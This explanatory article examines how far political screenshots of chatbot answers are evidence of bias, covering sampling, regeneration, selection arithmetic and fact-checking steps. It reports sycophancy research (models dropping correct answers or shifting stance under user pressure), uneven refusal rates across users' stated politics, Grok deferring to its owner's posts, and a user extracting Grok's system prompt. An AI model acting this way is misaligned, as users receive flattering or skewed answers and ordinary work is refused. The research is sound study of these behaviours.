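# Regenerated chatbot answers as political evidence: how to judge, rebut and verify a chatbot screenshot

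## Why the same question gets different answers, and what a screenshot leaves out

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok generate each answer anew, partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. People post these answers in political arguments, usually as screenshots, to accuse a company of bias or to advertise a product as unbiased. A user can keep regenerating an answer until one suits them, then post only that one. Readers cannot tell from the post how many other answers came first.

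On 18 February 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, posted a screenshot of four chatbots answering whether America is "on stolen land". According to Newsmax's *Musk* (2026), he had announced a test release of Grok 4.20 the day before and was posting many such comparisons on X. Grok's answer began with "No, the United States is not simply 'on stolen land'". ChatGPT gave yes as its "short answer", and Gemini said the matter is complex. Musk called Grok "BASED" and "the only AI that doesn't equivocate" on the question, although ChatGPT's short answer was also direct. Reporters disagreed about Claude's answer. Fox News counted it as ultimately a yes, while Landymore's Futurism article, *Elon Musk Boasts That Grok Says America Isn’t Built on Stolen Land*, described an answer that treated the question as contested and set out both cases.

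Futurism then put the question to Grok. The reply was that Indigenous peoples had originally held much of the land, and that many historians and legal scholars describe its acquisition as "theft, coercion, or violation of treaties". Landymore took this as a sign that Grok might not be so "BASED" after all. But he was comparing a single answer with Musk's, and his article doesn't give the version of Grok, the exact wording of the question or the number of tries. The answers could differ because of chance, a different version or a differently worded question. The three news accounts also don't report how many times Musk's question was run before he took the screenshot, and nothing in them shows that he chose among several answers.

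### How a chatbot draws an answer

Each of these products uses a language model, a program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Sampling* means choosing each token at random, weighted by those probabilities.

In an invented example, a user asks whether a city's rent cap helped tenants, and the model assigns 45% to "The" as the first word of the answer, 35% to "Yes" and 20% to "No". The software then draws a random number between 0 and 100. It writes "The" if the number is below 45, "Yes" if it is between 45 and 80, and "No" if it is above 80. If the number is 91, the answer starts with "No", and the model computes new probabilities for the second word based on the question and that "No". A sentence about landlords withdrawing flats from the market is now likely,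 and one about families saving money is unlikely. If the number had been 60, the same model would have answered the same question with "Yes" and probably mentioned the families first.

A *run* is one answer to one prompt under stated conditions, and the *answer rate* is the share of runs in which the model gives a particular kind of answer. Here the answer rate for an opening "No" is 20%, so a user who wants a "No" and keeps asking will probably get one soon (the arithmetic is in the next section).

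The first word of an answer can shape everything after it. On the test questions in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time and ChatGPT about 98%, and the rest of the answer then had to justify that choice. Less obvious words can also change the outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues took single answers from GPT-3.5, swapped in likely alternatives at each token, and let the model finish the text many times from each point. In one trivia question, the correct actress, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely final answer until token 34, where the probability shifted sharply to Mia Sara, who was wrong. Even punctuation marks could change the final answer. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example from a small Llama model, run with and without an adjustment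 that weakens its preference for common words. Both versions begin a sum with "There are 4 friends". One then adds a comma and leaves the birthday host out of the count, while the other adds "invited" and gets the sum right.

Those experiments used older or smaller models on questions with correct answers. Many newer models also generate reasoning, and sometimes run web searches, before the first visible word, so the random word choice that determines the answer may occur in text the screenshot doesn't show.

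*Temperature* is the setting that makes sampling more or less random. In the usual method the software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For the rent cap question the first word would come out as follows:

| First word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 55% | 45% | 39% |
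| "Yes" | 34% | 35% | 35% |
| "No" | 11% | 20% | 26% |

At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next piece, here "The". The section on repeatable answers explains why real services can vary even then. Developers can often set the temperature through a model's programming interface, but ordinary chat windows rarely show it.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested how often chance alone moves a political answer from one side to the other. It ran each prompt, on subjects such as abortion, immigration and gun control, five times on ten models at default temperature. It counted a prompt as contradictory if the five answers fell on both sides of the neutral midpoint. Depending on the model and the answer format, the rate was 0 to 17.4% of prompts for the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 0 to 4.3% for the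 three closed ones. Most prompts therefore stayed on one side, which should temper the idea that a chatbot will say anything if asked often enough. But five runs will usually miss an answer that appears once in fifty, and the measure ignores smaller shifts. A model that goes from a flat "no" to "it is complicated" has not crossed the midpoint, and Musk's post boasted about a difference of roughly that size. Grok was not among the ten models tested.

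### Regenerating, rephrasing and pressing

*Regenerating* means asking the chatbot to answer the same prompt again, which draws a new sample. The design guidelines of Cloudscape, Amazon's toolkit for building web interfaces, compare it to reshuffling a deck of cards, because the system replays exactly the same input but the output can differ. The guidelines distinguish this from typing "try again", which sends a new message that the model answers along with everything above it. Some retry menus also include options that change the request. According to Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?*, a help page for the college's own chat service, the retry icon there offers "Add Details" and "More Concise" as well as "Try Again".

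Rephrasing a question changes the probabilities from which the answer is drawn. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which a small Llama model's most likely answer changes from "no" to "yes" between two paraphrases with roughly the same meaning. Loaded words have a more systematic effect. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote matched questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The closed models varied widely around their average. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs and the other two in at most 0.9%.

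The language of the question can also change the answer. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested nine models on 24 disputes and found that, when the countries involved speak different languages, models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covered 14 languages, concluded that running a political questionnaire once is not enough to determine a model's political position. But some positions were stable, and none of the five prompting techniques that Alali and colleagues tried shifted any model on the blockade of Qatar.

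A third way to get a different answer is to object, argue or insist within one conversation. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models changed their stance significantly when the user supplied arguments for or against a claim, whether in a single message or over several. Models can also change their answers on plain facts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) studies models that drop a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. It also cites work in which small models, before any training as assistants, abandoned their answers about half the time when the user merely challenged them.

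A screenshot cropped to the last exchange looks the same whether the user regenerated the answer or got it by pressing the chatbot. A regenerated answer does respond to the question shown above it, but an answer obtained by pressing responds to the whole conversation, including the part cropped out.

### What the picture does not show

A screenshot normally contains a question, an answer and perhaps the name of a product. The conditions that produced the answer are mostly somewhere else:

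- The *attempt count*, meaning how many runs the user made before choosing the published answer. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* describes arrows that let the user step between versions of a reply, but those stay in the user's own window. ChatGPT may keep less. ZhurinovBeket, in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, complained on OpenAI's user forum that the count of regenerated answers had disappeared, and a second user's post, *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web*, describes retries that overwrite or hide the earlier attempt. These are two customers' reports, not documentation.
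- Earlier turns of the conversation. Lowell1775 (2026), in *I MADE GROK ANGRY*, a post on the conservative forum Free Republic, reproduces one racially charged question and Grok's refusal. The refusal mentions "this loop on the original request", which suggests that there had been more conversation than the post includes.
- Custom instructions (standing orders that a user saves in the settings) and memory, which carries details from old conversations into new ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues imitated this by placing a short biography of the user before each question. The gap between answers to self-described liberals and to self-described conservatives was 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and as much as 1.48 for one open-weight model. Researchers have tried it with real histories too: *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had participants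 rate how closely explanations of ten US political topics matched their own views, with and without their past conversations as context.
- The model version. "Grok" or "ChatGPT" in the corner of an image may stand for any of several models, and Musk himself said that Grok 4.2 would bring "improvements every week".
- What the chatbot looked up. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, "One word answer only". As Willison (2025), in *Grok*, recounts, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user's screenshot of the same prompt shows a search for Grok's own earlier statements, and the answer "Palestine". With the searches cropped out, the two images would contain one question and two opposite words.
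- The date. Companies give their chatbots hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, and can rewrite them at any time without releasing a new model. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2025) made this point about Grok after xAI had told it to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased. A question that Willison asked on 11 July met different instructions a few days later, because xAI had changed them in response to exactly this behaviour.

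Willison's post also shows that most of this is easy to supply. He gave the full prompt, the date, the product, the list of searches and a share link (a page on the provider's site that displays the saved conversation), and wrote that he had reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt.

### Existence, tendency and intent

People use a published answer to support three claims of very different strength. An *existence claim* is that the model produced this answer at least once. A *tendency claim* is that it usually or often answers this way. An *intent claim* is that the developer made it answer this way on purpose.

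A genuine screenshot establishes the existence claim, but political posts usually claim more. Musk's "doesn't equivocate" is a tendency claim about how Grok behaves in general, and it rests on one answer from each chatbot. He posted other comparisons in the same days, on subjects including critical race theory and affirmative action. Several answers that all lean one way are better evidence than one, but Musk chose which to post. An xAI spokesperson also made a claim about intent, telling Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "engineered to pursue maximum truth" and that "the woke mind virus" had lobotomized its rivals. After a post in which Grok answered "yes" and ChatGPT "no" to whether President Trump was right to authorize a strike on Iran, the podcast host Katie Miller wrote that it was now "clear which AI our military should be using".

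*The AI Platforms & the Only One That Appears Straightforward*, on the partisan news site Independent Sentinel, takes a similar step by presenting Musk's screenshots alongside remarks about "leftist Google" and left-wing OpenAI. The writer concedes that Musk's post might be biased, but adds that the site has used all four chatbots and found the same thing. Such experience is the right kind of evidence for a tendency, but the article gives no prompts or counts.

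Landymore makes a claim about intent from the other political side when he calls the boast the latest example of Musk "tampering with Grok" to make it match his own worldview. Musk has repeatedly rebuked Grok in public for citing mainstream news, which supports a general suspicion but doesn't show whether anyone at xAI shaped this particular answer. The reply Futurism got can't show how Grok usually answers either, because that requires knowing how often it gives each answer. But if Futurism asked the same version a comparable question, that one reply is enough to refute the stronger claim that Grok never concedes the point.

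Intent is the hardest of the three to infer from an answer. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions naturally suggested an instruction from xAI, but Willison found none when he got Grok to recite its system prompt, and he guessed that the behaviour was unintended. A few days later, xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it had none and looked for what the company or Musk had said. This is the company's own account, but it fits what Willison found. Five months earlier, Grok did have an instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from sources accusing them of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported, also for Fortune, that xAI's chief engineer blamed it on a former OpenAI employee on his staff. Someone had deliberately changed how Grok answered, but xAI denied that the company had intended the change.

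## Calculating how much one selected answer proves

How well a published answer supports a claim about a chatbot's tendencies depends on how many tries it took to get. If a chatbot gives some answer in one run out of twenty, a user who asks once will probably not see it, while a user who keeps regenerating for ten minutes almost certainly will, yet the two can publish identical screenshots.

### How many tries a wanted answer takes

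Call the answer rate p and the number of runs n. A single run fails to produce the wanted answer with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the next, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. In every other case the user gets the answer at least once, so the chance of success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a chatbot gives a particular answer 5% of the time, the chance of not getting it in 20 runs is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so 20 runs produce it at least once 64% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs, or 299 if the rate is only 1%. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

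| Answer rate | 5 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 2,995 |

If each answer takes ten seconds to appear, 59 runs take about ten minutes and 299 take about fifty minutes. Getting an answer that comes up once in a thousand runs would take more than eight hours of clicking, and few people would spend that long.

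The same arithmetic applies to a user who asks 20 different political questions once each, without regenerating any answers. If every question has a 5% chance of an embarrassing answer, he again has a 64% chance of getting at least one. He can truthfully say that he asked the published question only once, but for judging the evidence his attempt count is 20, because he would have posted an embarrassing answer to any of the other questions instead.

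### What the missing attempt count does to the evidence

Suppose a reader sees a screenshot and considers two hypotheses, one that the chatbot answers this way 80% of the time and the other that it does so 5% of the time. The standard way to weigh the screenshot is to calculate the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the screenshot under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

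If the poster announced the prompt in advance and promised to publish whatever a single run produced, the ratio is 80% divided by 5%, or 16 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis. A reader who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be 94% confident that the chatbot usually answers this way.

Now suppose the poster was willing to try up to 50 times, publish the answer as soon as it appeared, and post nothing if it never did. If the chatbot gives that answer 80% of the time, he was virtually certain to get his screenshot. If it does so only 5% of the time, he still had a 92% chance. The ratio falls to about 1.08 to 1, and a reader who started at even odds ends at 52%. The reader has learned almost nothing, because the post would probably have appeared either way.

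Finally, suppose the poster tried repeatedly but adds that the answer first came on run 30. That means 29 failures followed by a success. The probability of that sequence is about 1.1% if the rate is 5%, and about 4 in a thousand billion billion if it is 80%. The ratio now favours the 5% hypothesis by more than two billion billion to one. Nobody should take a number like that literally, since the poster may have miscounted, but it leaves no real doubt about which of the two rates fits better. It doesn't take 30 runs to reverse the conclusion either:

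| Wanted answer first came on | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Run 1 | 16 to 1 for the 80% rate |
| Run 2 | 3.4 to 1 for the 80% rate |
| Run 3 | 1.4 to 1 for the 5% rate |
| Run 5 | 32 to 1 for the 5% rate |

Selecting an answer therefore ruins the evidence only if the poster leaves out the number of attempts. A poster who reports 29 failures before the chosen answer has given readers a decent idea of how often the chatbot gives that answer. Without the number, the same screenshot could reflect strong evidence that the chatbot tends to give that answer or strong evidence that it doesn't.

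Readers usually have some opinion about how the poster behaved, and a screenshot loses most of its weight as evidence well before they think he probably cherry-picked it. If a reader is 90% sure that the poster ran the prompt once, but allows a 10% chance that he was willing to try up to 50 times, the ratio drops from 16 to about 6. If the reader thinks the two are equally likely, it is less than 2.

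Selection doesn't weaken the claim that a chatbot can give a certain answer, even if that answer came on run 400. Selection also matters less when the alternative to a high answer rate is a tiny one. If the alternative rate is 0.1% instead of 5%, a poster with 50 tries has only a 5% chance of getting the answer at least once. His screenshot then favours the 80% rate by about 20 to 1. So the value of an unexplained screenshot depends on whether the chatbot might plausibly give that answer a few percent of the time, which has to be measured.

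### Refusing for one politician and complying for another

Accusers often put two answers side by side, one in which the chatbot refuses to write a joke about a politician and one in which it writes a joke about his rival. Chance can produce such a pair, just as it can produce a single odd answer, even though the comparison looks controlled because only the name differs.

Suppose an unbiased chatbot refuses 30% of such requests, whichever politician they concern. If a user asks about politician A and then about politician B, the chance that it refuses only for A is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. The chance that it refuses only for B is the same. If A's supporters repeat the paired test ten times, they have about a 90% chance of getting at least one pair in which the chatbot refuses only for A. B's supporters have the same chance of getting the reverse. Both camps can therefore publish a genuine screenshot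 that appears to show discrimination against their side.

A user who wants a particular pair of answers can get it faster by regenerating each answer separately. Regenerating the first until it suits him, and then the second, takes fewer than five runs on average, while waiting for both to suit him in the same run takes nine or ten.

A real bias would make the screenshot only slightly easier to obtain. Suppose the chatbot had a serious bias, refusing 60% of requests about A and 10% of requests about B. Ten paired tries would produce at least one refusal about A alongside an answer about B more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 90% for the unbiased chatbot, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

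Refusal rates of this size do occur. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested the effect of user biographies, GPT-6 Luna initially refused 17% of the prompts on abortion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 30% and Claude Haiku 5.5 72%. But these rates are averages over many prompts, so a model that refuses 30% overall may refuse some questions every time and others never. In that case, regenerating an answer would not change whether the model refuses.

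### Ten thousand people who each ask once

Selection can happen even if nobody regenerates an answer. Suppose 10,000 people each ask a chatbot the same question once, and it gives an outrageous answer 0.1% of the time. About ten people will get an outrageous answer worth posting, and the rest will get ordinary answers that nobody would share. Each person who posts a screenshot can truthfully say that he asked only once.

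For a reader, the effective number of attempts is 10,000. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one person in the crowd gets such an answer is over 99.99%, so seeing one barely helps the reader tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 80%. About ten people would get it at the lower rate, and their reports may even look like independent replications. Ten reports would be informative if the reader knew how many people had asked, since a rate of 80% would have produced about 8,000. But nobody counts the people who asked and saw nothing unusual.

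This weakens the defence that a poster is known to be honest. His honesty rules out deliberate regeneration, and it would justify the 16 to 1 ratio if the reader had picked him in advance, but the reader came across him because of the answer he got. A reader can avoid this problem by deciding to run the prompt once himself and count whatever comes back, though if the chatbot gives the answer 5% of the time, he will miss it 19 times in 20.

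### When the runs are not independent

The formula assumes that p stays the same from run to run and that no run affects the next. Answers within one conversation break the second assumption because each depends on the earlier turns. Regenerating an answer, or opening a new chat with memory switched off, comes much closer to an independent draw.

The calculation also fails when a model's settings leave little room for chance. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) point out that a model which always picks its most likely answer gives essentially the same response each time a prompt is repeated. Counting 50 such repetitions as 50 observations would greatly overstate the evidence, so they ran their tests at a temperature of 0.5. With a model that always picks its most likely answer, someone trying to get a particular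 answer to screenshot would have about the same chance of success in 50 tries as in one.

Answer rates also differ between users. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put identical questions to six models and varied only what the asker said about himself. Presenting the asker as a conservative Republican shifted the answers considerably. Refusals can depend on the user too. In the biography test by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 25.5% of prompts from self-described conservatives, 16.2% of those from liberals and 11.9% of those from users described as neutral. Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives 13.5% of the time and liberals 3.1% of the time.

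Such differences affect how likely repeated asking is to produce a particular answer. Suppose half of all users have saved instructions that give them a 10% chance of some answer, and the other half never get it. The average rate is 5%. If 59 randomly chosen users ask once each, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them gets the answer, as the formula predicts. If one randomly chosen user asks 59 times, the chance is only about 50%, because half of all users never get the answer however often they ask.

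Averages taken over different questions mislead in the same way. In *XRepoSkill* (2026), an AI system attempted a set of software tasks four times each, with an average success rate of 58.6%. If that rate had applied to every task, the system would have solved 97% of them at least once and 12% of them all four times. It actually solved 89.4% at least once and 32.7% every time. Some tasks were easy for it and others nearly hopeless, so repeated attempts gave less new information than the formula assumes. Political questions probably vary in much the same way.

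The answer rate can also change overnight. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot configurations through their ordinary consumer interfaces, twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. He asked them to score 40 actions of the last four US administrations from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. He found three changes in the services that month that left little or no trace in the interface.

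Claude Opus 5 became noticeably more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. The share of actions it scored at exactly zero, meaning no material long-run effect, rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. Its stated knowledge cutoff did not change, and Vasilyev could not find the cause. Mistral's chatbot became milder and less confident on 27 September, when the company moved his account to a new interface. The most visible sign of the move was a renamed option. Claude Sonnet 5 also gave different answers on the six days in September when its stated knowledge cutoff was later than usual.

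Someone who wanted Claude to give a noncommittal answer about a president's policy would have had far better odds in the third week of September than in October, though the screenshot would have shown the same product name. Differences between users and questions generally make one person's long session less likely to produce the answer he wants than the formula predicts. Changes over time can help him, since he can try again after an update, when the probabilities are different.

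### How much political answers vary in practice

*Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement, though it is now mostly of historical interest. In October 2023, four people each typed the same 28 questions about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine into Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat, opening a new chat for every question. The researchers graded all 336 answers by whether they fully matched, partly matched or contradicted a baseline set by experts. The grades differed on 53% of the questions (about 15 of the 28) between two of the people using Bing Chat, and on 3% (one question) between two of those using Perplexity.

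Two answers could receive different grades without contradicting each other, since a partial match counted separately. But some answers did conflict. Asked whether Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas, Bard told one person that it had not and another that it was a realistic possibility. On other questions, all three chatbots consistently denied that Nazis rule Ukraine and that Ukraine had faked the Bucha massacre, and agreed that Russia invaded in 2014. The companies have since replaced the models behind these products, so the 53% should not serve as an estimate for today's chatbots. Makhortykh and colleagues thought chance was the most likely explanation for the differences but could not fully rule out personalisation.

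Vasilyev's figures for 2026 are much lower. He ran each prompt twice in a row, in new temporary chats. The two scores for the same presidential action had opposite signs less than 1% of the time for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. Switching to another chatbot on the same day changed the sign in 4.3% of comparisons. All five configurations gave Obama's and Biden's actions a positive average score and those of both Trump administrations a negative one. For most of these actions, any single score a user chose to publish would have been close to the typical answer.

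The averages don't show that on a few questions he could have got almost any score. Across all chatbots and days, the scores for Trump's reshaping of the federal judiciary ran from −5 to +5. Biden's expansion of parole and asylum admissions scored positive 54% of the time, negative 29% and zero 17%. A user drawing at random from those answers would need nine tries for a 95% chance of a negative score, or four for the same chance of a positive one. Some of that spread comes from differences between chatbots, so regenerating within a single one might take longer. But a low average rate of disagreement gives little protection if the disagreements are concentrated on a few questions. If all of Gemini's roughly 4% disagreement came from four of the 40 actions, its two runs would contradict each other about 40% of the time on those four, and ten tries would nearly always be enough to get either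 sign.

Vasilyev's method also favours steady answers. The chatbots had to return a number and a comment of at most 100 characters for each item, and he repeated any run in which they refused or broke the format. His results therefore don't measure how often a chatbot refuses, the usual subject of the paired screenshots. Just shuffling the list of actions from one day to the next seems to have added to the variation.

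How much chance matters depends heavily on the model. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran each prompt with contested terms or slanted premises five times and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest answers on a five-point scale. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap was less than 0.02 points for Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, and between 1.5 and 1.7 points for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. Most models' answers varied more when they could respond in their own words, as chatbots normally do. The gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from about 0.1 points to more than 0.5, although its answers still almost never switched sides on an issue.

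Chatbot judgments also vary between runs outside politics. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged persuasive arguments in three complete runs, each with a different seed (the number that fixes the random draws). GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment in all three runs 89.8% of the time, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so only 58.5% of the time. A user who wanted a particular verdict could have got it much more easily from MiniMax.

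Full political questionnaires look steadier than single answers because much of the random variation cancels out across dozens of responses. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular test that places people on an economic and a social axis, four times each in English, Spanish and French. The differences between languages varied from run to run with a standard deviation of at most 1.09 points, on axes that run from −10 to +10. Some differences were far larger than that, such as GPT-3.5's move of 4.8 points to the right on the economic axis when the test was in French instead of English. But GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.064 points apart on the social axis in English. Their order could easily have been reversed in another set of runs, so a post announcing which of the two is more libertarian would be reporting random variation.

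How much one answer proves also depends on the subject of the question. Alali and colleagues asked about each dispute in three different wordings, at a high temperature of 0.9, so differences between a model's answers could come from chance or phrasing. Even so, no model changed its answer on whether women should have equal rights or whether China is committing human rights violations in Xinjiang. DeepSeek consistently took the opposite side from the other eight models on Xinjiang, so a screenshot of it defending China's conduct there would probably be representative, though three answers can't rule out a rare exception. But eight of the nine models gave conflicting answers within three tries when asked which side is justified in the Kashmir dispute.

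## Checking a screenshot that is already circulating

To check a political screenshot, a journalist needs to establish that the image is genuine, recover the conditions of the original run, rerun the prompt, rerun it with the other side's politician, and publish the counts, in that order. The image has to be checked first because measuring how often a chatbot gives an answer is useless if somebody typed that answer in by hand.

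The checker also needs to know what the post claims. In New Zealand, people shared screenshots of conversations with Meta's Llama 3 as proof that NIWA, a national research institute, was seeding clouds to make rain. AAP FactCheck asked NIWA about this for *Inaccurate AI chatbot outputs fuel NZ cloud-seeding conspiracy claims*, and the institute's chief data scientist replied, "We don't do any cloud-seeding research." That settled the claim about rain, and rerunning the prompt would not have helped to check it. The procedure below is for posts that make a claim about the chatbot, usually that it favours one side.

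### Is the image genuine?

Anyone can change the text of a web page, as it appears in their own browser, in less than a minute. On most desktop browsers, the user right-clicks a sentence, chooses "Inspect", double-clicks the words in the panel that opens and types new ones. The browser draws the new words like any other text on the page, so the font, colour and spacing are correct. The change exists only on that computer and disappears when the page reloads, but a screenshot taken before then preserves it.

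MakeUseOf, a consumer technology site, describes a slower method that takes five minutes and basic Photoshop skills, and shows a real and a fake ChatGPT conversation side by side. It suggests looking for mismatched fonts and misplaced interface elements, but warns that no detection method is guaranteed. Those clues can reveal clumsy image editing, but not text changed in the browser, which leaves no such traces. A forger can also ask a chatbot to make the picture. Jordan News' *Investigation Flags ChatGPT on Fake News* reports that tests of AI assistants by the German newsroom CORRECTIV produced a fabricated screenshot of a news article in a browser window.

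Forged social media posts are easier to expose than forged chatbot conversations. When an image circulated of a Truth Social post by President Trump that seemed to show AI writing his messages, Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, could see that the post wasn't on Trump's account. A private chatbot conversation has no public timeline, so the checker should ask the poster for a share link. The linked page comes from the provider's server, so the poster can't alter it in his browser (a later section covers what these links record). The lack of a link proves little, since people delete conversations or have private reasons for not sharing them. A poster who won't publish a link may still agree to open the conversation on a video call and reload the page, since reloading removes any simple edit.

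The company may know whether an answer is real, but it has an interest in the outcome. In May 2024 Google drew ridicule for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. In a blog post titled *AI Overviews*, Google admitted that some of the embarrassing answers were real but complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots". It said dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression "never appeared".

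People could not tell which screenshots were fake by how absurd the answers were. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the summaries were telling people to eat one to three rocks a day, advice that came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Quartz reported as fact that AI Overviews had suggested a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, then quoted Google's denial that dangerous results on depression had ever existed. Google's post gave no evidence about individual screenshots, so outsiders had to take the company's word.

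Chatbots are unreliable for checking whether a screenshot is authentic. In June 2025 someone forged a post in which Elon Musk taunted the husband of Katie Miller, who had gone to work for Musk. According to Lead Stories (2025), Grok told a user that the post "likely existed and was deleted", and that this would fit Musk's patterns. Musk said it was fake. Forgers try to sound like the person or product they are imitating, so a resemblance is weak evidence of authenticity. AFP's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) describes the same problem on a larger scale during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan, when people who asked chatbots to verify claims were given more falsehoods.

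### Recovering the prompt and its conditions

The checker should ask the poster for the prompt as text, along with everything before it in the conversation. Even a sympathetic paraphrase can change the request. In early 2023, people circulated ChatGPT's refusal to write in favour of fossil fuels. James Joyner, a professor of security studies, wrote in Outside the Beltway's *WokeGPT?* that it was not hard to argue that fossil fuels had contributed to human happiness. A reader objected that the prompt had actually asked for ten paragraphs in favour of using *more* fossil fuels, which is a different argument.

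The checker should also ask which model version the poster used, what saved instructions or memory it had, whether it searched the web, and when it gave the answer, which may be long before the screenshot was posted. Another question is how many times the poster tried. He may not remember, or may lie, but an answer such as "about the tenth go" would completely change what the screenshot is evidence of.

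If the poster doesn't reply, which is common, the checker can run the prompt in a new account with default settings and say so. This can't recreate a run that depended on unusual instructions, so it is a weak test of whether the chatbot produced the answer in the screenshot. It is a better test of whether the chatbot tends to give that answer, because a post about what "ChatGPT" says normally implies that ordinary users would get the same answer.

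### Rerunning it a fixed number of times

Each rerun should start in a new conversation, with memory and saved instructions switched off unless the original used them. Before starting, the checker should write down how many runs to do. Otherwise, they could stop when the results suit them, as the poster may have done.

The checker also needs a written rule for what counts as the disputed answer. When Fox News asked ChatGPT for an argument in favour of fossil fuels in 2023, it refused and then offered to argue for renewable energy. When asked for a poem admiring Trump, it declined but offered one that "objectively describes" his impact. A checker who waits until the answers are in to decide whether the poem reply is a refusal can move the count in either direction. It is safer to have a colleague classify the answers with the politicians' names blacked out.

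Suppose the checker never gets the answer in the screenshot. The usual way to put a ceiling on its answer rate p is to take the chance of n misses in a row, (1 − p)^n, and find the value of p at which such a blank would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for more than a handful of runs the ceiling is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound.

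| Runs, none with the answer | 95% upper bound on the answer rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Twenty runs without the answer are therefore enough to reject the claim that a chatbot usually gives it, at least under the conditions tested. If the true rate were 80%, the answer would be missing from all 20 runs in only about one in a hundred trillion such tests. But the same result is only weak evidence against the claim that the chatbot can give the answer at all, because an answer with a 5% rate has, as calculated earlier, a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs.

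If twenty reruns fail to reproduce the answer in a screenshot, that doesn't show the image is forged. Suppose either the poster invented the answer and the chatbot never gives it, or the image is genuine and the chatbot gives that answer 5% of the time. Twenty reruns are certain to miss the answer in the first case and have a 36% chance of missing it in the second, so the result favours forgery by less than three to one. If the genuine rate is 1%, the ratio is only 1.2 to one. A fact-checker who writes "we could not reproduce this, so it is fake" is concluding too much from a small sample, as is someone who treats one screenshot as proof that the chatbot regularly gives that answer.

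A positive count has a margin of error too. If the answer comes up in 17 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 62% to 97%. The checker can say that the chatbot usually answers this way, but has little evidence of how rare the exceptions are.

### When the chatbot has changed in the meantime

All of this assumes that the checker is testing the same system the poster used. A check by Lead Stories (2024) shows what can go wrong otherwise. On 16 January 2024 an Instagram user posted a 23-second video in which a woman asks Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, what "they" are spraying in the sky. Alexa answers that it is nanoplastics, aluminium and barium, supposedly to cool the planet. Believers in the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory took this as confirmation.

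When Lead Stories asked Alexa the question on 18 January, it replied, "Sorry, I don't know that one." A checker who stopped there could easily have called the video a hoax. But Lead Stories had also written to Amazon, and a spokesperson confirmed that the recording was authentic. She said the answer was an error that the company had fixed earlier that week. This admission is much stronger evidence than Google's denial because it went against Amazon's interests.

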